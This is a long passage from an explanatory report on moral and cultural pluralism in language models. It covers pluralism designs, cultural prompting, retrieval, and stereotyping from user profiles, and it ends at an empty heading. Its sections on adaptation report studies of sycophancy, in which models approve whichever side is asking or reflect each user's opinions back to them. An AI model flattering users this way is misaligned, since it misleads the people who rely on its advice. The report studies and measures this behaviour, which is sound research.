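Pure deference would let the model help the brother if the local norm favoured him, which is a serious flaw. The appropriateness view and Varshney's proposal are harder to apply. Their concern for people who lose out and common duty to avoid harm give the model reasons to refuse, but neither guarantees a refusal if the people who set the norms or adapt the model agree with the brother. To protect the sister reliably, both would need a minimum standard that local decisions can't override.

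Even this minimum has a disputed boundary. Many families arrange introductions and leave the final decision to the couple, and a model that treated every arranged marriage as forced would insult millions of people. Other cases fall between arranged and forced, such as when a mother says that a refusal will break her heart, or relatives ask again every week for a year. The age at which people can consent to marriage is also disputed, including in the West. In 2025, most American states still allowed some marriages under 18.

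Local knowledge matters even when the moral answer is clear. Suppose the sister writes to the model instead. In one country it may be safest for her to call the police, while in another the police may take her back to her family. A model that gave the same practical advice everywhere could endanger her even if it applied the right principle. It can take local facts into account without accepting local views about whether she may refuse.

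### Is any position neutral?

People who accuse a model of cultural bias can mean different things. The positions in this debate imply different definitions of bias, so what counts as a fault in an answer to the student would depend on the definition used.

| Position | What counts as bias | Example of a biased answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Weaker protection for some people because of their culture | Telling her to obey because she is Muslim |
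| Deference | Judging a community by outsiders' norms | Telling her that adults should ignore their parents |
| Okin's feminism | Taking powerful members' views for the whole group's | Quoting only male clerics on what Islam requires |
| Overlapping consensus | Relying on a doctrine that others can reasonably reject | Arguing from atheism, or from scripture she may not accept |
| Appropriateness | Applying one setting's norms in another | Answering alike in a mosque's app and a university's |
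| Decolonial critique | Treating Western morality as the neutral starting point | Asking her to justify covering her hair, but not uncovering it |

No answer can avoid all of these charges. If the model gives the parents' wishes more weight, it becomes less open to the charge in the second row but more open to the one in the third. Johnson and colleagues compare bias to the viewpoint of a photograph, which people can identify and take into account but can't remove. Leibo and colleagues similarly argue that every decision about a shared AI system satisfies some groups more than others.

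The model cannot stay neutral by withholding judgment either. If it declines to comment on the brother's plan but still polishes his messages, it has helped him. If it presents forced marriage as something cultures differ on, it treats his sister's refusal as just one opinion among several. Companies can settle the clearest cases with fixed rules, but they then have to defend their choice of which cases the rules cover.

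A model can still be even-handed without being neutral. Suppose another student's secular parents threaten to stop paying her rent unless she takes off her headscarf. The details may justify different advice, for instance if only one of the students would be in danger at home. But if the cases differ only in the direction of the pressure, a model that calls one threat coercion and the other parental guidance is applying a double standard, wherever its developer has set the minimum.

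## Should a model give several answers, adapt to the user, or mirror the spread of opinion?

A minimum standard rules some answers out, but on most moral questions it leaves several that reasonable people could accept. Julia Haas and her Google DeepMind colleague William Isaac suggested in *MIT Technology Review* that a model could handle these questions by giving a range of acceptable answers, or by having a kind of switch that turns moral codes on and off to suit the user. Haas thought developers would probably need some combination. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) had already defined similar designs more precisely, along with one that copies the spread of opinion in a population.

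### Definitions and measures

A model with *Overton pluralism* presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. If W(x) is the set of reasonable answers to question x, and M(x) is the set of answers in the model's response, one measure is

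coverage = |M(x) ∩ W(x)| / |W(x)|

A response that covers half the reasonable answers scores 0.5. A response can score 1 even if it includes unreasonable answers, so evaluators need to check for those separately.

A model with *steerable pluralism* can be given an outlook, such as a religion, a philosophical theory or a single value, and gives answers that follow from it. People who know the outlook can score how faithful each answer is to it, and the average score measures the model's steerability. Checking only that answers change with the outlook is not enough, because the model may have switched to a stereotype.

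A model with *distributional pluralism* gives each answer about as often as members of a chosen population do. The measure D from the discussion of survey tests can be used to compare the two distributions, and a D of 0 means they match perfectly.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that anyone who claims a model is pluralistic also has to say whose views define success. A model that covers every view common among Americans may still miss some that are common in Korea.

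### One question, three models

Suppose someone asks only, "Is it wrong to move my father into a care home?" A woman in Seoul asks the same question, but adds that she believes children should look after their parents at home, that her father has dementia, and that she works nights. The table summarizes each model's answer. The percentages are invented.

| Design | User with unknown background | The woman in Seoul |
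|---|---|---|
| Overton | Some people think children owe their parents care at home. Others think that finding good professional care fulfils the duty. Others think it depends mainly on what he wants. | The same three views, applied to dementia and night shifts |
| Steerable | What do you feel you owe him, and what does he want? | By your own standard you owe him safe care, and he isn't safe alone at night. Try relatives or a night carer first. If that fails, a home may be the way to keep your duty. |
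| Distributional | "No" in 60% of conversations, "only as a last resort" in 30%, "yes" in 10% | "No" in 25%, "only as a last resort" in 45%, "yes" in 30% |

The definition of steerable pluralism does not cover what a model should do when it has no outlook to follow. The model in the table asks for one, but a developer could instead give it a default, which would bring back all the problems with defaults.

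The distributional model's answer to the woman reflects the spread of opinion in South Korea but not what she said about her own beliefs. A developer could narrow the population to Koreans who believe in caring for parents at home. Narrowing the group brings this design closer to steering, but Wu and Bodhwani warn that it leaves fewer survey respondents from whom to estimate opinion.

### Who decides what is reasonable?

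Overton pluralism requires someone to list the reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping similar answers, and keeping those with enough support. In the invented population above, 10% say that moving a father into a care home is wrong. The model's answer to every worried daughter would include this view if the threshold were 5%, but not if it were 15%. A low threshold also risks false balance, where a fringe opinion gets as much space as a common one. The model could state how much support each view has, though Sorensen and colleagues note that this is difficult for models.

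Developers' restrictions also affect the list of answers a model gives. *POW* (2025) reports that most of the models it audited would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for ones that are economically right-wing and socially liberal. Refusing to defend authoritarianism may be a reasonable choice for a company, but free-market liberalism is a mainstream view in many countries.

In the largest direct measurement of Overton pluralism, *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 people in the United States and used 60 questions, including "Should children look after parents in their old age?" Each participant answered three questions in writing, voted on other people's answers, and rated from 1 to 5 how well responses from eight models represented their own view. Software then grouped people who had voted alike. A model counted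 as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4.

The eight models covered 39% of the viewpoints on average, after adjusting for question difficulty. DeepSeek V3 scored highest (0.42) and Gemma 3-27B lowest (0.35), with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in between. A viewpoint was missing from all eight models' answers 31% of the time.

On gun control, seven of the eight models covered none of the six viewpoints. The other, o4-mini, covered two, which together accounted for 66% of participants because one of them, support for stricter laws, was so common. A bland summary can apparently mention a position without satisfying the people who hold it, so a low score does not always mean the model left a view out.

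The scores also depend on small groups. About 60 people answered each question, and one of the six viewpoints on universal basic income seems to have belonged to a single participant. Satisfying that person raised a model's score as much as satisfying the majority. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore also report a score that weights each viewpoint by its popularity. That score averaged 0.48.

They later added GPT-5.1 (0.33), Grok-4 (0.35) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.19), using only the 15 political questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions of the human ratings. In a check on the original models, this method overestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.10, so small differences between the newer models mean little. o4-mini scored 0.36 on the same questions, so the newer models had not clearly improved.

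A politically neutral model may still cover few viewpoints. Among seven models that another study had rated for political slant, the more neutral ones tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41). With so few models this could be chance, but a plausible explanation is that a cautious centrist answer can seem neutral and still omit most of what people think.

Models also have trouble recognising viewpoints. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, found that models overestimated how many viewpoints a discussion contained and misread concessions. For example, a model might count "I know some homes are excellent, but I couldn't do it to him" as support for the move, although the writer opposes it. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that coverage scores do not show which topics are missing. Two models could each cover half the views on care homes, but one might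 omit views at random while the other omits every religious view.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues studied only people who lived in the United States, so their results provide little evidence about other cultures. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralism and related subjects and found none that measured Overton pluralism by country or by subgroup within a country.

A complete range of views can still be of little use to the person asking. The woman in Seoul probably knows that people disagree about care homes, which may be why she asked. She has to decide what to do about her father being alone at night, and three summaries of other people's opinions do little to help her decide.

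### Adaptation and flattery

A steerable model can help her more because it works from her own beliefs, but it has to know what they are. If she had written in Korean and said nothing about herself, the model would have had to guess and might have stereotyped her. The developer also has to decide which outlooks a user may choose, because the brother who wanted to frighten his sister into marriage would choose a moral code in which sisters obey.

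The switch may also work better for some codes than for others. *MOREBENCH* found that models favoured certain philosophical theories, especially Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and Immanuel Kant's ethics of duty. If these theories dominate a model's reasoning, it may reason less well from a Confucian account of what children owe their parents.

A model that knows the user's outlook can use it to flatter her, which researchers call sycophancy. Adopting someone's values is different from approving whatever they want to do. A model that reasons faithfully from her belief in caring for parents will sometimes tell her that her plan falls short of it. A sycophantic model would approve a care home if she seemed to want one, and would also tell her outraged brother that he was right.

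One test for flattery gives a model the same conflict as told by each side. If the model clears both narrators, it is probably siding with whoever is asking. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used this test on disputes from a Reddit forum. A model trained with the paper's new method cleared both sides less often than the other models compared, and its remaining errors did not lean towards blaming the user. Some flattery therefore comes from training, and developers can reduce it.

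Overton pluralism has the same problem. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) broke people's written answers to subjective questions into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's response covered. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed. Testing a model only on questions that don't reveal the user's beliefs will therefore overestimate the range of views it gives to users who have said what they think. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that a model can look pluralistic across a population while reflecting each user's opinions back at them. If the model gives the daughter only the case for the care home and her brother only the case against it, it has covered both views, but neither sibling has heard the other's.

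Steering a model towards a group's opinions can also affect its answers on other subjects. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, steered four small open models towards 13 American groups, such as Democrats and people on low incomes. They then tested the models on factual questions and on personal conflicts that gave no clue to the user's group. In the conflicts, an online community had already judged the person asking to be in the wrong.

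Models trained on Republican answers affirmed the person less than before in all four cases, while models trained on Democratic answers affirmed them more in three of the four. But the Democratic versions were also less likely to accept the person's account of the conflict, and they gave up fewer correct factual answers when challenged. So the training did not make them more sycophantic on every measure, and averaging the measures would have hidden most of the changes. Zhao and colleagues caution that some of the shifts may reflect the group's moral views, such as those about family duty, rather than sycophancy.

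Adding a group label to the prompt did little to make the models represent that group. On questions where groups' most common answers differed, the models chose the right group's answer 29% of the time without steering, 30% with a label, and 41% after the more effective kind of training. The label still changed how the models treated users, so a company that adds a line about the user's group could get the side effects with hardly any of the benefit.

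### Answers in proportion

A distributional model treats users differently by chance. With the invented shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the probability that two people who ask about the care home get the same answer is

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

They get different answers 54% of the time, even if they are a brother and sister asking about the same father. Neither answer depends on his illness or his wishes. This is a poor way to reach a verdict under the definition of moral competence, because the morally relevant considerations do not determine which answer the user gets.

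A model that mirrors the spread of opinion also repeats popular prejudice. If 20% of a population thinks that a daughter, but never a son, should give up her job to look after a parent, the model will give that answer to one in five users. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers, which again raises the question of who decides what is reasonable.

Choosing whose views to reflect is also difficult. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) asks whether a model should reflect its users worldwide, a local community, experts, or groups that have historically had little say. It also points out that inequality affects recorded opinion, and that opinion changes. Views on care homes recorded twenty years ago, for example, may come from a time when most families in a country still had somebody at home during the day.

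A good match with the whole population can hide serious errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two equally large groups. In a version about care homes, 80% of city dwellers and 20% of villagers approve, but the model swaps the two figures. It still correctly predicts 50% approval overall, so D is 0 for the whole population but 0.6 for each group.

Ordinary chatbots do not work like this, partly because of how developers train them. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that training a model to be a helpful assistant mostly removed irrelevant content and combined into one longer response what the model would have spread over several before that training. The gap that Russo and colleagues measured between models' verdicts and people's is therefore a failure only if the model is supposed to mirror opinion.

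### Accepting a view and leaving it alone

A model can acknowledge that several views are legitimate and still prefer that everyone held one of them. In *How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT?* (2026), Nurit Novis-Deutsch, Zohar Elyoseph and Tal Elyoseph of the University of Haifa tested for this by comparing four chatbots with 335 people. They gave GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the questionnaire *The magic wand survey* 30 times each.

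It describes 12 pairs of people who disagree, for example about the death penalty, belief in God, or whether wives should obey their husbands. The respondent chooses the person they identify with more, then rates from 1 to 5 whether both people could be justified, which the researchers call cognitive pluralism. The respondent also rates how likely they would be to use a magic wand that painlessly made everyone think or act like the person they chose. Reluctance to use it counts as behavioural pluralism.

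The chatbots scored well above people on cognitive pluralism. On behavioural pluralism they scored about the same as people overall, but lower on some moral issues, including the death penalty. Israel National News reports that most of the chatbots chose to turn supporters of the death penalty for murderers into opponents, and also preferred Western liberal positions on women's status and religious values. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most pluralistic and GPT-4o the least.

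The highest score on this survey is not necessarily the best. One pair is a professional thief and a man who works for his living. In another, the two people disagree about whether to keep a religious minority out of a swimming pool. Respondents score as more pluralistic if they would leave the thief and the segregationist as they are, though many people would call that indifference to the victims. The death penalty is a better test because democracies differ on it.

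The term "behavioural" is also too strong, since the chatbots only picked numbers on a scale and were told not to explain their choices. All four models date from 2024. The distinction is still useful for judging real advice. A model could list three views on care homes, call each one understandable, and then steer every user towards the care home. It would do well on coverage even though it nudged millions of families towards the same choice.

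### Matching the design to the task

For personal advice, a combination of Overton and steerable pluralism is probably best, which fits Haas's view. When the model knows nothing about the user, it can briefly set out the main considerations and ask the question most likely to change its answer, such as what the father wants. Once the user has described her values, the model can reason from them, but it should still mention a serious objection, including one from people who share her outlook. Sorensen and colleagues note that members of a group can disagree, so a model steered to that group may still need to give a range of answers. For example, Koreans who believe strongly in duty to parents do not all agree about care homes.

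Distributional pluralism suits research on public opinion. A health ministry that wants to know how people might react to a plan for more care homes needs an accurate spread of answers rather than a single thoughtful verdict. The ministry knows which population it means and can check some of the results against a real survey. A model advising one person can use the same information without choosing its answer at random. It can tell the user, for example, that about 60% of people in her country accept care homes, and she can decide how much that fact matters.

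An agent, a model that acts on someone's behalf, cannot rely on any of the three designs alone. Suppose a family asks one to arrange the father's care. It can describe three options, but it can book only one. If it follows the values of whoever owns the account, it may ignore everyone else, and if it chooses in proportion to opinion, it is running a lottery with the father's home. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences into one decision can be useful when a system has to act. But there are different ways to combine them. Suppose the family rate the options from 0 to 10:

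| | Care home | Paid carer at his home | Move in with his daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Daughter | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Son | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 5 | 2 |

A rule that picks the highest average rating would choose the care home, although the father hates the idea. A rule that protects the person who does worst would choose the paid carer. Both rules treat the father's wishes as one rating among three, even though he is the one who would have to move. If he can still make his own decisions, his refusal should rule out the care home, whatever its average. If he can't because of his dementia, the agent needs to find out who has legal authority to decide for him and leave the booking to that person.

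## What happens when a model is told who the user is?

A steerable model needs information about the user, and the easiest place to put it is the prompt. A developer can name a country, tell the model how to think about culture, add survey answers from similar people, or list the user's age, education and job. A small company can do any of this without the data and computing power that retraining requires.

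### Naming a country

Cultural prompting tells a model to answer as, or for, a member of a given culture. After measuring the default values of eight models, Luther and Brown repeated the survey with a system prompt that named China, France, India, Iran, Japan or the United States. They added up how far each model was from the six countries it was supposed to represent. The total fell for seven of the eight models. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it fell by about a quarter, from 1,037 points to 792. Llama 3.1 was the exception, moving away from the named country in five of six cases.

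The prompt also failed for some countries. When told to be French, all eight models ended up closer to the United States than to France. GPT-5, for example, was 159 points from France and 75 from the United States. The models' combined distance from France rose from 1,310 points without the prompt to 1,489 with it, so the prompt made them less representative of French people. Results for Iran also got slightly worse, while those for India improved by 22%.

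GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 changed their answers most from one country to another, and Luther and Brown think they changed them too much. Neither was among the three models closest to the real scores. Models told to be Indian or Chinese expressed the strongest national pride, which took their scores further from the survey's. A model that makes countries look too similar by default can therefore exaggerate their differences when a prompt names a country.

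*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) cites work in which cultural framing brought only limited gains on value surveys, although combining answers prompted for several cultures and languages widened the range of perspectives. Variety is easier to produce than accuracy, because a stereotyped portrayal of France adds as much variety as an accurate one.

### Reasoning like an anthropologist

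A model might do better if it thought about the person before answering. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) tested this with the World Values Survey. The study matched 303 Egyptians with 303 Americans of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status, and had models answer 30 questions as each person. The ordinary prompt described the person and asked only for the number of the chosen answer. The "anthropological" prompt first told the model to consider how insiders and outsiders see the culture, the person's social and economic position, their values and experiences, and the time and place they live in.

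The researchers counted exact matches and also used a softer score that gives partial credit:

score = 1 − |m − h| / (k − 1)

Here h is the person's answer, m is the model's, and k is the number of options. On a four-point question, an answer one step away scores 0.67. With the anthropological prompt, GPT-3.5's average score on the Egyptian survey rose from 0.483 to 0.510, and its exact matches rose from 24.4% to 28.4%. The prompt also narrowed the gap between well-off, educated Egyptians and poorer, less educated ones, whom the models had represented worst.

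The better prompt still gave the wrong answer more than 70% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, because the researchers left out answers on which the matched Egyptian and American agreed. Asking the questions in Arabic helped GPT-3.5 about as much as the better prompt did, but made Llama 2 worse. The ordinary prompt didn't let the models reason before answering, so part of the gain may come from reasoning in general rather than from the anthropology.

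A deeper problem is that the prompt includes an instruction to consider the person's experiences but no description of them. Anthropologists learn about people by living among them for months, whereas GPT-3.5 had to infer a working-class woman's life in Aswan from a list of six attributes.

### Borrowing answers from similar people

Retrieval supplies some of the missing evidence by searching a collection of documents and adding relevant material to the prompt. *ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) does this with the records of 97,221 World Values Survey respondents. A language model summarised each respondent's values and background. To answer for a new person, the system finds the 100 respondents with the most similar backgrounds, picks the best three, and gives their value summaries to the model.

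The researchers tested it on six other surveys, covering Europe, the United States, China, India, Latin America and Africa. They reduced every answer to agreement or disagreement and counted how often the model got it right.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Description of the person | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| Description and three similar people's values | 62.0% | 59.8% |

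Retrieval helped both models, but less than the description did. Accuracy was modest given that the questions had only two possible answers, and neither model got above 54% on the Chinese survey. When GPT-4o mini was given summaries of ten people instead of three, its accuracy fell to 60.7%.

Giving a model real people's values can at least show it that similar people disagree. In one example, the system had to predict what a 63-year-old married Presbyterian in the United States thought about sex before marriage. It found a divorced graduate with progressive politics and a married man with moderate views, both Protestants of about the same age. A model that sees both has less reason to assume that older Protestant men all think alike. But the prompt then tells it to infer the answer from the values of the closest match, so the prediction is still a guess based on someone else.

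Retrieval also depends on what is in the collection. *CORAL* (2026) points out that rewriting or translating a search cannot help when local evidence is missing or when globally popular sources crowd it out. Models may also fail to use good evidence they are given. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built on short stories about social norms in 75 countries. Even with the relevant norm in the prompt, the best model judged the behaviour correctly about 82% of the time, compared with about 95% for people.

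Detail about the individual seems to help more than data about similar people. *SimVBG* (2025) turns a person's survey record into a life story before prompting the model to answer for them, and reports accuracy more than 10% higher than with retrieval. Most companies, however, know far less about a user than a survey team does, and are more likely to have a short demographic profile.

### What a profile does to the individual

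A profile can make a model's answers more accurate on average while making them less individual. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested this on seven models, using 1,000 randomly chosen people from the World Values Survey. Each model answered 55 questions on each person's behalf, five from each of 11 subjects, such as religion, migration and trust. The researchers compared three conditions:

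- With *no profile*, the model answered from its general perspective.
- With a *profile*, it saw the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status.
- With a *dialogue*, it saw a conversation of up to five turns about careers or investments, in which GPT-5 had played the person.

They measured alignment as the average correlation between the model's answers and the person's own:

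alignment = (1/N) Σ_u r(m_u, h_u)

Here N is the number of people, m_u is the model's set of 55 answers for person u, and h_u is that person's real answers. The correlation r is 1 when the two sets rise and fall together perfectly. It does not measure whether the model's answers are too high or too low overall, so a model that placed every answer two points too high could still score 1.

The second measure compares both sets of answers with the centre of the person's group, c_g, which consists of the group's median answer to each question:

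homogenisation rate = (1/N) Σ_u 1[ ‖m_u − c_g‖ < ‖h_u − c_g‖ ]

The bracket is 1 if the model's answers are closer to the centre than the person's own answers are, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a clerk's answers are four units from the typical clerk's, and the model's answers for him are two units away. The bracket is then 1, and he counts as someone the model has pulled towards his group. The researchers calculated the rate separately for groups based on each of the six attributes, then averaged the results.

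| Model | Alignment, no profile | Alignment, profile | Pulled to group, profile | Pulled to group, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
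| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Profiles improved alignment in five of the seven models. Two of those, Llama 3.1 70B and QwQ 32B, started from weak defaults and gained a lot. GPT-5.1 gained only 0.029, but for four in five people, its answers were closer to the centre of their group than their own answers were. For comparison, the researchers replaced the model's answers with those of another member of the same group, and these were closer to the centre about 50% of the time.

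To check that the pull was related to the groups, Zhong and colleagues used a permutation test. They shuffled the group labels among the 1,000 people, recalculated the rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. If a model gave similar answers for everyone, the real labels should produce about the same rate as the shuffled ones. For the five models that profiles had helped, the real rate was significantly higher for all six attributes, on average between 4.7 and 8.1 standard deviations above the shuffled results.

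The test shows that these models' answers depend on the groups people belong to, but not that this dependence accounts for everything above 50%. If shuffled labels gave a rate of 75%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the real labels gave 80%, the real rate would be five standard deviations above the shuffled one. But 25 of the 30 points above 50% would still come from answers that were close to the middle for any group.

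### Is a good guess a stereotype?

Zhong and colleagues call the pattern stereotyping, meaning that the models apply a group's typical values to an individual regardless of evidence about that individual. They do not claim that the models are prejudiced, and their measure cannot show whether they are, because an unprejudiced forecaster who knew only someone's group would also predict the group's typical values.

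Suppose five people in a group rate how justifiable divorce is at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10. A forecaster has to guess the rating of one of them without knowing which. If the guess is a, the average squared error is

V + (a − μ)²

where μ is the group's average and V is the variance of its ratings. Here μ is 5 and V is 4. No guess can reduce V, so the best choice is a = 5, with an average squared error of 4. That guess is closer to the centre than four of the five people are, which gives a homogenisation rate of 80%. Over 55 questions, hardly anyone matches the group's median every time, so a forecaster who always gave the median would score nearly 100%.

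A forecaster could lower the rate to about 50% by copying the answers of a random member of the group. The answers would then vary more like people's answers do, but the average squared error would double to 8. The 50% baseline is therefore a poor target for a model that knows only a profile, because reaching it would mean adding random variation unrelated to the user.

In both the Llama and the Qwen families, the larger model pulled more people towards their groups than the smaller one, but its answers were also better aligned when it had a profile. Zhong and colleagues conclude that larger models exploit stereotypes more effectively. However, one would expect both results if larger models were simply better at using the limited information in a profile.

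Other results are harder to explain as good forecasting. In five of the seven models, profiles made the differences between groups larger than they were among the real respondents. A good forecast would reduce the variety within each group but keep the average gap between, for example, young and old people about the same. Exaggerating that gap is an error that fits the ordinary meaning of a stereotype. The profile also lowered Qwen2.5 7B's alignment, while the model still pulled 69.4% of people towards their groups. Zhong and colleagues take this as evidence that the pull does not come from seeking accuracy. It could equally come from a forecast that went wrong, but the user would be no better off.

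We would learn little about an individual from even a perfect forecast based on a profile. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 the profiles of 16,000 people in 32 countries, including their country and religion, and asked it to predict their answers to 36 questions on family and gender roles. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with individuals' answers, so they accounted for about 8% of the variation. Its estimates of country averages had a correlation of 0.50 with the real averages, which are easier to predict because individual differences cancel out.

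The errors were smallest in Iceland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, and largest in South Africa, the Philippines, Thailand, Slovenia and India. A company that used profiles to personalise advice could therefore give its Indian users worse advice than its Swedish ones, even if it treated every profile the same way.

The harm comes from treating the forecast as the person's own view. Suppose 70% of women with a certain profile disapprove of divorce. A pollster who predicts that each of them disapproves will be right 70% of the time. A chatbot that acts on the same prediction might leave legal separation out of its advice to all of them. Three in ten would get advice based on a view they do not hold, and they could not object because they would not know the chatbot had assumed it.

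These errors also fall repeatedly on the same people. In the example with five ratings, the guess of 5 is right for one person and three points off for the people who answered 2 and 8. A model that guesses the typical view will therefore serve internal minorities worst whenever they dissent. Average alignment can still rise, because the people near the middle gain more than the dissenters lose.

### When the whole group matters

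The defence of guessing near the average applies only when the task is to guess one person's answer. Companies that use models to stand in for a whole group, for example in market research, need to know how opinions vary within that group.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared models with 3,200 people in the United States. The researchers told GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two smaller open models to speak as a member of one of 16 groups, such as Black women, people over 58 or people with impaired vision. The questions were open-ended and covered subjects such as immigration or what it is like to belong to the group.

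The models gave less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted each set of 100 answers into five categories, the two GPT models' answers usually fell into only three. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models often described how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored. The human participants gave more complicated accounts, including one from a person who used both "he" and "they". Wang and colleagues attribute this narrower range to training that rewards a model for predicting the most likely text.

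They also found that a model's answers resembled what outsiders think about a group more than what its members say, most consistently for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. Answering as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 began a response about immigration by explaining that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. Text that names a group is often written by outsiders, and partially sighted people writing about immigration seldom mention their sight. Flattening puts members' answers too close to the group's typical answer, but here the model also gets the typical answer wrong, which can't be excused as minimising error.

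The researchers tried two remedies. Replacing the label "Black man" or "Black woman" with a typical name usually brought answers closer to what members of those groups said, probably because names appear next to people's own writing. Names worked less well for White men and women. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's word choices more random, increased variety, but GPT-4 started to produce nonsense before it matched the variety of people's opinions. All four models date from 2023, and newer ones may know more about these groups.

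For research on a population, it is better to ask a model directly for the spread of opinion. Dillion and colleagues had models estimate either the share of people who would choose each answer, or the average answer and how much answers would vary. For the questions on family and gender, the best of these estimates matched the real distributions more closely than the combined answers of 500 simulated people per country. Asking directly also avoids having a model impersonate anyone.

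### Guesses from names and other clues

A model may infer a user profile even if the company never writes one. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) point out that chatbots receive names when users give them, when a task involves a CV, or when a memory feature stores them from earlier conversations. They found that models made strong assumptions about users' cultures from names alone, and that these assumptions can assign people to the wrong culture or oversimplify the one they belong to.

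A name is weak evidence of someone's values. It may come from a spouse, an adoptive family or a grandparent's religion. Its meaning also depends on where the user lives. A user named Maria could be a Catholic in Manila, an atheist in Stockholm or an Orthodox Christian in Athens. Even when a name correctly indicates someone's background, it identifies only their group, so it has the same limits as a profile.

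Other clues can be even more revealing. For *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote conversations in which a user indirectly revealed their country, for instance by mentioning a national shop or writing a phone number in the local format. The best model in each of four families, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4, could name the country about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two.

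The researchers then asked about the temperature, distance or price shown in a picture. The models often answered in the wrong units for the user, even though they could work out the country when asked. Telling them to infer the user's background before answering largely fixed this in the stronger models.

The same instruction could do damage in moral advice. Miao and colleagues chose units because each country has a standard. Someone in France needs the temperature in Celsius whatever they believe, so correctly guessing the country is enough to choose the unit, but not to know what that person thinks about divorce. A developer who saw how well the instruction worked for temperature and applied it to every subject would teach the model to infer a user's family values directly from their phone number.

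Researchers can also reach different conclusions depending on which clue they use, as *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) states in its title. A company that finds no problem when it tests its chatbot with explicit labels should therefore also test it with names and ordinary conversation.

### Listening to the user

A conversation can give a model evidence about the person instead of the group. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, all seven models pulled fewer people towards their groups when given a dialogue than when given a profile. For GPT-5.1, the rate fell from 80.8% to 32.4%. The researchers argue that a short label prompts the model to retrieve a group's typical values, while a conversation adds details about the individual to the same facts.

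But moving away from the group did not bring GPT-5.1 closer to the individual. A rate of 32.4% means that for about two-thirds of people, its answers were at least as far from the group's centre as the person's own. Yet its alignment was 0.539 when given the career dialogues and 0.574 when given the investment ones, compared with 0.584 when given no information about the person. DeepSeek-V3 also did worse with dialogues than without any information.

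One likely reason is that the conversations covered topics that reveal little about a user's views on religion or migration, such as a 57-year-old Serbian clerk asking which short course will raise his pay. A small model's inferences can also be unreliable. When Llama 3.1 8B answered for the clerk after one conversation, it wrote that he had no confidence in elections but chose the option for "a great deal" of confidence.

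The comparison between profile and dialogue isn't entirely fair either. The clerk's profile placed him in Europe, while his dialogue named Serbia. The profile prompt also asked for a personalised response, whereas the dialogue prompt told the model to adopt the user's perspective. Either difference could have affected the results.

The length of the conversation mattered for some models. In the career dialogues, GPT-5.1 pulled 85.1% of people towards their groups after one turn and 80.5% after three, but only 23.6% after five. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell more steadily, from 61.6% to 36.6%, and Qwen2.5 72B's stayed above 70% throughout. So a developer cannot assume that this effect will fade within a few messages. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) raises the possibility that the topic of a conversation also acts as a demographic clue.

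Zhong and colleagues also used 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. Three of the four models tested gave answers further from the group's centre than they had with a profile. This suggests the effect does not depend on GPT-5 playing the user. However, the comparison measured only distance from the group, not whether the answers matched what those users believed. A better test would use conversations in which people discuss the subject in question, then compare the model's answers with those people's own answers.

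### Asking and correcting

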